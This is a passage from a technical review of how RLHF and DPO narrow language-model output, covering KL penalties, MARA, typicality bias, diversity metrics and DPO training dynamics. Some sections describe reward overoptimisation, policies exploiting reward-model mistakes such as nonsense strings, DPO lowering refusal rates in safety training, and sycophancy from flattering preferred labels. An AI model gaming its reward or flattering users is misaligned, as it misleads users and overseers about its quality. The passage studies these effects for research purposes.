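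Sinha and colleagues state that this result holds regardless of any KL regularisation, but their proof contains no KL term. A penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the reference model's odds, so it can in principle undo the drift. In practice, the penalty may be too weak if $\beta$ is small, or it may act too late. If the penalty is part of the reward and the algorithm compares sampled answers with one another, a run that has stopped producing 2s has no samples from which to learn to produce them again.

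They divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples are "1" and 4 are "2", each "1" gets a reward of $1/0.75$, or 1.33, and each "2" gets $1/0.25$, or 4. The probability of the rarer answer then rises toward that of the more common one. Without a KL penalty, the policy should settle on probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

The team tested this change on puzzles with many valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and GRPO with a KL penalty. They measured the share of valid solutions that the trained model could find. Rescaling the rewards raised this share from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. The cause-and-effect result depended on the settings, and with some combinations of group size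 and other choices, the model found only 18% of the solutions.

This variety lowers the average reward unless every valid answer earns the same reward. If one answer scores 1 and another 0.5, choosing them with probabilities proportional to their rewards gives an average of 0.83, while always choosing the better answer gives 1. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended chat. Nearly every poem in a group of samples is unique, so each has the same frequency and the rescaling changes nothing unless someone decides which poems count as the same. The method also does not work directly with versions of PPO that use a second network to estimate expected reward.

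### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), avoids the need to count identical answers. It uses the balance condition to calculate the bonus that each rare good response would need in order to become as likely as a common one. The steps for each batch of sampled responses are:

1. Choose a reward threshold above which a response counts as good. For a verifiable reward this can be a fixed number, and for a learned reward it can be a high percentile of the batch.
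2. Among the good responses, find the one that the reference model considers most probable. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$.
4. Leave all other rewards alone, and train as usual with the KL penalty.

Putting the new reward into the tilted distribution cancels the reference probability of $y$, so every good response has the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$. The bonus needed to do this can be tiny. If the reference model writes "1" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time, then at $\beta = 0.01$ a bonus of 0.014 for each "2" makes the two equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce the numbers in nearly equal shares, and they were correct as often as the ordinary runs.

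The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with a learned reward model. They drew ten responses to each creative prompt in a set and scored them with a second, larger reward model. RLOO in the table compares each response with the average of the others, as GRPO does. MARA used the same kind of algorithm, so RLOO is the fairest comparison for it.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct ideas in ten responses |
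|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's improvement in training reward was between 3% and 5% smaller than RLOO's, but it scored higher with the second reward model. The gains in variety are less certain. The number of distinct ideas has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's advantage over RLOO could be due to chance, although the forward KL version's advantage is larger. Neither version restored the variety of meaning that the model had before training. Ordinary training had reduced the number of distinct ideas only slightly, so this was not a severe case of collapse.

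MARA also carries a risk that may not show in average scores. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it effectively relaxes the KL penalty for high-scoring responses, and those responses include the reward model's worst mistakes. With a threshold of 1, all three replies in the false-belief example would count as good, including the nonsense string, and MARA's target would give each a third of the probability. An ordinary penalty with $\beta = 0.25$ would limit the nonsense string to 0.005%. Training might never sample the string, but the target no longer keeps its probability low. MARA is therefore safer with a verifiable reward than with a learned one.

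### Labellers' taste for familiar text

So far, the argument has treated equally good responses as earning equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they usually don't, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + c\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

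Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, and $c$ measures how much labellers favour text that the reference model finds probable. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Any positive $c$ raises the reference probabilities to a power above one, $1 + c/\beta$, which shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. If the reference model produces three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, setting $c$ equal to $\beta$ gives a power of 2 and changes the shares to 78%, 20% and 2%. If $c$ is ten times $\beta$, the power is 11 and the first joke's share rises to 99.95%. If the three jokes received equal rewards, lowering $\beta$ would not change their original shares.

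Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset. Raters had given both responses in each pair the same mark for correctness. The researchers measured a response's familiarity as its average log probability per token under a large pretrained model. When a response's familiarity relative to the other response in its pair rose from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, its predicted chance of being judged more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

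The estimated weight was about 0.6, but it cannot be used directly in the formula because it applies to the average log probability per token, and the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Raters may also be partly right to prefer familiar text, since the more familiar of two equally correct responses can be clearer. The experiment shows that this preference exists, but it does not measure how much of it is unjustified.

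In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues propose recovering variety without retraining by prompting a model for several responses and an estimate of each one's probability. They report that this raised an automatic diversity score for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, averaged over several models, while a judge's quality score fell from 84.0 to 82.8. For poems, diversity rose from 11.4 to 21.9 and quality fell from 61.9 to 61.0.

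Much of this improvement comes from asking for several responses at once. A request for a list without probabilities scored 58.8 for jokes and 18.3 for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking only for all the answers, or somewhat worse. Either prompt can reveal variety that the model still has, but a person who asks for one joke will still get the usual one.

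### A separate weight for entropy

A developer could also change the penalty itself. In the KL penalty, a single coefficient, $\beta$, multiplies both the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

which has the optimum

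$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/\alpha}\;e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the policy less sensitive to small differences in reward.

The main example is a question on which people disagree. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer one answer, 20% prefer the other, and the reference model gives both equally often. With the ordinary penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, and the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives that answer 80% of the time, matching the share of labellers who prefer it.

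Whether a model should favour the majority's preference depends on why the labellers disagreed. A model asked about taxes might reasonably reflect the range of opinion, but a model asked for a fact should not give the wrong answer 20% of the time because 20% of labellers were careless. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority improves the answers.

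Removing the KL penalty would make the loss of variety worse, even though Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty. A small $\beta$ weakens both the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model. Raising only $\alpha$, the weight on the entropy bonus, can produce more nonsense because $\alpha$ also appears in the power on the reference probabilities. In the false-belief example, raising $\alpha$ to 1 while keeping $\beta$ at 0.25 reduces agreement from 83% to 57% but increases nonsense from 0.005% to about 5%. An ordinary penalty with both weights at 1 would have kept nonsense negligible and balanced agreement and correction more evenly.

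In practice the loss of fluency was milder. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, using a version of their method that learns directly from preference pairs. They kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and raised $\alpha$ to as much as 11 times that value. Quality eventually fell, but the responses never became mostly nonsensical. Sampling an ordinarily trained model at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens, produced almost entirely nonsense above a temperature of 1.5. Their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than temperature sampling on all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures.

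On maths problems, the added variety helped only when the problems were hard and the model had many attempts. The ordinary penalty did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, a model with extra entropy was slightly worse on a single attempt but beat the ordinary model by 10% with 128 attempts. Many of the ordinary model's attempts repeated solutions it had already tried. This advantage requires something that can check the attempts and pick out a correct one, so a chat user who reads a single reply would see only the lower average quality.

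## Variety measured in chat models

If training reached the tilted distribution, a large enough $\beta$ would give the policy nearly the same variety as the reference model. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this happens in practice, and in the most detailed one, raising $\beta$ made responses less varied. The answer also depends on whether researchers measure variety in wording or in ideas, because a model can have much of one and little of the other.

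### How researchers measure variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) measures two kinds of variety. Per-input diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is how much the answers in a set differ when the set contains one answer to each of many prompts. A model that always names a cat "Luna" has low per-input diversity. The unpenalised SuperHF model, which gave the same refusal to unrelated questions, had low across-input diversity.

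Researchers score the difference between answers in several ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | The words and short phrases in the answers | One idea in many wordings looks varied |
| Embedding distance | Lists of numbers that a network computes to represent each answer's meaning | Different ideas on one topic can look alike |
| Contradiction score | Whether sentences from two answers contradict or imply each other | Different ideas often don't conflict |
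| Functional count | Whether the answers do different things | Someone must define what counts as different |

Kirk and colleagues measure variety in word sequences with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which corrects for longer texts repeating more words. They measure variety in embeddings as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so identical answers score 0.

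Suppose a user asks three times how to sleep better. One model replies "Skip coffee after lunch", "Avoid caffeine this afternoon" and "Drink no espresso past midday". Another replies "Try a cooler room", "Try a darker room" and "Try a quieter room". The first model never repeats a word but gives the same advice each time. The second gives three different pieces of advice, though only half of its words are distinct.

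Trained models show the same disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from the pretrained OLMo 3 model with stories from a fully trained version. The trained model's wording was more varied, with the EAD score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

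### Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues compared three ways of adapting the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: supervised fine-tuning, best-of-n sampling with $n = 16$, and PPO with $\beta = 0.05$ and the supervised model as the reference. They tested summarisation of Reddit posts using Stiennon and colleagues' data, and instruction following using models that another team had released.

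GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each output with a reference answer. The models were also tested on prompts unlike their training data. The summarisers summarised news articles, and the instruction-followers answered a public mixture of requests and a set of multi-step instructions.

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on every test set. Best-of-16 sampling did better than reinforcement learning at summarisation but worse at following instructions. All three summarisers lost a similar amount of quality when they moved from Reddit to news. On multi-step instructions, the reinforcement-learning model lost much less quality than the supervised one.

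But reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied. The team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The reinforcement-learning model's summaries of the same post were far more alike than the supervised model's when compared by word sequences and by embeddings, although the contradiction score barely differed. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less.

The paper gives exact figures for a second family of models, OPT, which the team trained on the same summarisation data. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

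| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same post, EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same post, embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Different posts, EAD | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Different posts, embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The trained model wrote almost the same summary of a post every time, but it still wrote different summaries of different posts. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, lost variety across posts too.

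Best-of-16 sampling also used the reward model, yet it kept about as much variety across posts as the supervised model. Kirk and colleagues conclude that using a reward model cannot fully explain the loss of variety. Choosing among 16 samples adds at most 1.84 nats of divergence from the supervised model, and this smaller shift may also explain why best-of-16 lost less variety.

Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a tension between generalisation and diversity. Their evidence for lost diversity comes only from summarisation, where a user may not want many different answers. Early tests on instruction-following showed no meaningful difference in diversity, which they attribute to using measures designed for short texts.

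### Whether a stronger penalty restores variety

The penalty pulls the policy towards the supervised model, whose outputs were much more varied, so Kirk and colleagues expected that a stronger penalty (a higher $\beta$) might trade some quality for variety. They trained LLaMA summarisers with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values gave less variety among summaries of the same post, and generally worse summaries too.

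The tilted distribution cannot explain this result, because it lies much closer to the supervised model at $\beta = 1$ than at $\beta = 0.01$. Training must therefore have ended at a distribution other than the tilted one.

Kirk and colleagues do not explain why, but their settings suggest one possibility. The training software rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. When a large $\beta$ means that changing the policy would gain little, most of the remaining variation in the advantages is sampling noise, and rescaling gives that noise as much influence as a real signal would have. Alternatively, training may have followed the penalty's reference term more closely than its entropy term, in which case a larger $\beta$ would push the policy towards the supervised model's few most probable summaries.

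The paper tests neither idea. It reports how far the policy drifted in the main run but not at the other values of $\beta$, so readers cannot check whether the stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference. The error bars in the sweep show variation between posts, not between training runs.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B increased diversity and lowered the reward-model score, as the tilted distribution would predict. They cite Kirk and colleagues as earlier evidence that the penalty controls this balance, although Kirk and colleagues' sweep found no such trade-off.

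Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues increased $\beta$ by half, while Kirk and colleagues increased it a hundredfold, and variety might rise with a small increase but fall with a large one. The two teams used different models and training software, and Kirk and colleagues froze the first 80% of the network's layers. Their reward models also differed, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 may not have been equally strong in both experiments.

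Sun and colleagues' result shows that a stronger penalty can increase variety, but two values of $\beta$ on one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. The wider sweep shows that developers cannot count on the increase.

Sun and colleagues also tried to increase variety without changing $\beta$. They trained a small network to predict the reference model's next internal state from its current state and the chosen token. The policy received a bonus whenever it chose a token other than its most probable one, and the bonus grew with the prediction error. As the network learned to predict the results of familiar choices, the bonus for those choices became small.

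For Gemma-2B on Reddit summaries, ordinary training lowered the share of distinct word sequences from 0.40 to 0.21, and the bonus raised it to 0.28. The bonus therefore recovered 37% of the lost variety in wording, but only about 18% of the lost embedding distance. The reward-model score was slightly higher than with ordinary training, so this modest gain in variety did not lower measured quality.

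On a broader set of instructions, the measures again gave conflicting results. After ordinary reward training, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model used more distinct word sequences than the supervised version, but the average similarity between its answers rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

### Variety among good answers

A model that often writes nonsense or broken code scores well on most of these measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only variety among answers of adequate quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify a function's inputs but not what it should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs.

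Suppose a supervised model and a preference-trained model each write 32 programs. The supervised model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the preference-trained model writes 24, of which only 12 are different. Half of the preference-trained model's valid programs are redundant, but it still gives the user 12 different valid programs, compared with 8 from the supervised model.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Tülu models. Preference-trained models had more effective diversity than supervised ones, although their valid programs contained more duplicates. The advantage was clear for models trained by reinforcement learning, but not statistically significant for those trained by direct preference optimisation alone.

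The team's main score for code wrongly counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 52%, even though it produced only one distinct working program. The creative writing test avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Preference-trained models also scored higher than supervised ones on this test, although the scores depend on a language model's judgments of quality and similarity.

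Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety was among correct answers, using tasks whose answers can be checked. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss was among correct programs, and the rest came from the disappearance of incorrect ones. The share among correct answers was 57 to 64% on maths problems and 83% on instructions with precise formatting rules. Measuring variety across all answers can therefore exaggerate the harm greatly on one task and hardly at all on another.

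Losing variety among correct answers still has a practical drawback. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One model's correct answers were twice as varied as the other's. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the more varied model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

### Sameness across chat models

Switching from a repetitive model to another helps a user only if the models give different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

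Those scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that the team measured for answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32% of them above 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

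Schaeffer and colleagues also read the answers for their content. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and Jiang and colleagues had not measured how often people choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues made a small attempt to collect human answers, but it failed because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

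The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that diversity across models had fallen significantly over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures to 15 open models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. The sentence measure also agreed better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42).

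Results for repetition within a single model were more consistent. A model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Model sizes and designs also changed over those years, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one part of training.

A KL penalty does little to prevent different models from resembling each other. It pulls each policy towards its own reference model, and if two developers build their supervised data from the outputs of the same few chatbots, their reference models will already be similar. Later training can bring the models even closer. Qiu and colleagues measured the embedding distance between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 across their training stages. It fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, then only slightly, to 0.164, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

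### Supervised data or reward training

Karouzos and colleagues show most clearly how much variety is lost at each training stage. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's score.

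| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think models, supervised fine-tuning accounts for the entire net loss of variety. Their supervised data came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source caused the steep drop. The Instruct models started from the Think models' supervised version and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, but preference training then removed more than a third of the variety they had left. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 58% of the Instruct models' loss, and the two later stages for 42%.

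The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety without any KL penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty may help preserve it. However, these models also skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison cannot isolate the penalty's effect. They solved only 50 to 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model, and some of their extra variety consisted of mistakes.

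Kirk and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a learned reward with a KL penalty, a method that none of the OLMo 3 models went through. It reduced variety far more than reward training did in the OLMo 3 models. In the largest OPT model, it removed 87% of the embedding distance that supervised fine-tuning had left between summaries of the same post. Reward training accounted for none of the net loss of variety in the OLMo 3 Think models and two-fifths of it in the Instruct models, so the available studies do not support a single figure for its share of the narrowing.

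The penalty can preserve at most the variety that supervised fine-tuning left in the reference model. For the Think models, that was 38% of the pretrained model's variety.

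## Direct preference optimisation and its built-in reference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), used in OLMo 3's preference training, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It also uses a reference model, but in the loss rather than in a penalty on the reward. The loss compares the policy with the reference only on the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, so it restrains the policy less than it appears to.

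### Deriving the loss

Penalised training starts with a reward and ideally ends at the tilted distribution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked backwards: given a policy, which reward would make it the tilted distribution? Taking logarithms of $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

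Nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

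where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio in place of the score.

During training, the software calculates the probability that each model assigns to the responses in the dataset, without generating new responses from the policy. Developers can calculate the reference model's probabilities once and store them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that generated the responses as the reference. If it is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that.

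In the paper that introduced DPO, summaries of Reddit posts from a DPO-trained model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge, against 57% for PPO. On a task with a known reward, DPO also achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same drift from the reference model.

### One training step

Each step moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big].$$

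The term in brackets raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the factor in front sets how strongly. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log probability of −50 and the rejected one −45. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so $m = 0$. Later in training, the policy gives the two responses −48 and −63. The log-ratios are then 2 and −18, so $m = 20$.

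| | Push at $\beta = 0.1$ | Push at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, $m = 0$ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Later, $m = 20$ | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

A larger $\beta$ makes the first steps stronger, but the push fades much sooner. The push also depends on the reference. If the reference had also given the two responses log-probabilities of −48 and −63, $m$ would still be zero, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the same policy would get a push four times as strong.

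With one label per pair, the push to increase $m$ weakens as $m$ grows but never reverses, so the loss keeps falling. If many labellers judged the same pair and 56% chose the first response, the opposing pushes would balance at $\beta m = 0.24$, or $m = 2.4$ nats when $\beta = 0.1$. A variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead uses the loss $(\beta m - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $m = 1/\beta$ and pulls the policy back if $m$ exceeds that value.

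### Responses outside the dataset

The derivation leads to the tilted distribution only if the comparisons cover every possible response. Real datasets contain a minute fraction of them. In the earlier brain-myth example, the reference model corrects the user 60% of the time, agrees 40% of the time and almost never writes a certain string of nonsense. Suppose the dataset contains only a correction preferred to an agreeing reply. These two policies then have exactly the same DPO loss at every $\beta$:

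| | Correction | Agreement | Nonsense | $m$ | Drift in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 93.75% | 6.25% | almost 0% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Second policy | 0.6% | 0.04% | 99.36% | 2.3 | 20.6 |

An ordinary KL penalty would be large for the second policy, because nearly every response sampled from it would be the nonsense string. DPO would miss this because it never samples from the policy.

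The loss doesn't favour that string either, so where the probability goes depends on how the network generalises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After training on a single preference, the network gave substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, though the results varied a good deal between runs.

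Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the restraint weakens as training proceeds. Near the start, the loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta m}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 m^2}{8}.$$

The middle term widens the margin, and the squared term restrains it. If the responses came from the current policy, the squared term would on average push in the same direction as a KL penalty. DPO takes its responses from a fixed dataset, so this match holds only while the policy is close to the reference. In a small example with four possible responses, the squared term and the KL penalty pushed in nearly the same direction at large $\beta$, but could push in opposite directions at small $\beta$.

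### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall while both responses become less probable. Some decline is normal. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

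which is negative for any policy that has moved. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that summaries improved at first as this average fell, then got worse.

The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3% at its lowest, but other spellings of "yes" gained probability, so the meaning of the answer stayed the same. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the biggest gainers, so training the model to disagree made it more likely to agree.

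The cause is the similarity between the two answers. A language model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. With invented two-number vectors, that direction is $(3,1) - (4,-1) = (-1,2)$:

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
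| No (preferred) | (3, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, −1) | −6 |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +5 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both, because the subtraction has removed most of what the two negative answers had in common.

Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They had two chat models write two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal states, prevented the drop.

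A second mechanism, which *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* calls the squeezing effect, can narrow a model's output. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, each with its own adjustable score, and training pushes down only the last. One gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 80%, 14%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The most likely response gains ten points, even though the rejected one had only one to lose. In this simple setting, an equal push up on a preferred response would cancel the side effect. In real text, the two pushes stop cancelling after the first word on which the responses differ, because the model then predicts the next word of each from different preceding text.

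The effect grows as the rejected response becomes less likely, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which makes long DPO runs more prone to it. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked the probabilities of several versions of the responses to 500 training prompts. Under DPO, all of them lost probability to the output that was already most likely, even when supervised fine-tuning came first. This could plausibly lead to mode collapse, though the experiment did not measure how varied the model's own samples were.

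### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies still deteriorate with too much training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, which falls to zero once $\beta m$ reaches 1. They tested each loss at seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the dataset's own.

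With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In runs with a weak restraint, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data, while the model kept drifting. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. Models trained with IPO drifted less than the others at the same $\beta$, and the win rate of the largest one declined little or not at all.

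The team fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they aren't enough to determine the curve's exact shape.

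Length explains part of the decline. The team measured how well a response's length alone predicted its log-ratio, and so its implicit reward. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and for models held closer to the reference, which suggests that a policy held close to the reference learns the simplest feature first. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation.

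The training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses both had almost no relation to the quality of a DPO policy's summaries. A developer therefore has to generate responses and judge them to find where quality peaks.

### Reweighting pairs and adjusting β

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the missing restraint by giving more weight to pairs the current policy would still write. They multiply each pair's loss by

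$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. If the policy gives the preferred response a tenth of its reference probability and the rejected one a hundredth, the weight is 0.001 and the pair practically drops out.

In summarisation tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at $\beta = 0.01$, several other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. The reweighted version levelled off at about 30 nats without a test set to decide when to stop. However, the reweighting mainly slows training and does not pull the policy back towards the reference model. For the nonsense-writing policy in the table above, the weight would be 0.00001, so training would almost stop.

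In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose a separate $\beta$ for each pair. They combine the policy's and the reference model's token scores to estimate what slightly higher and lower values of $\beta$ would have produced. They then raise or lower the pair's $\beta$ if doing so would separate the two responses better. Pairs that confuse the policy tend to get a higher $\beta$, which strengthens the push on them, as in the first row of the earlier table of pushes.

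With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, from 40.3% to 46.4%. The rule depends on how well the policy separates the labelled responses, so it does not protect against sycophancy when flattering responses are labelled as preferred.

### Adding a stronger anchor

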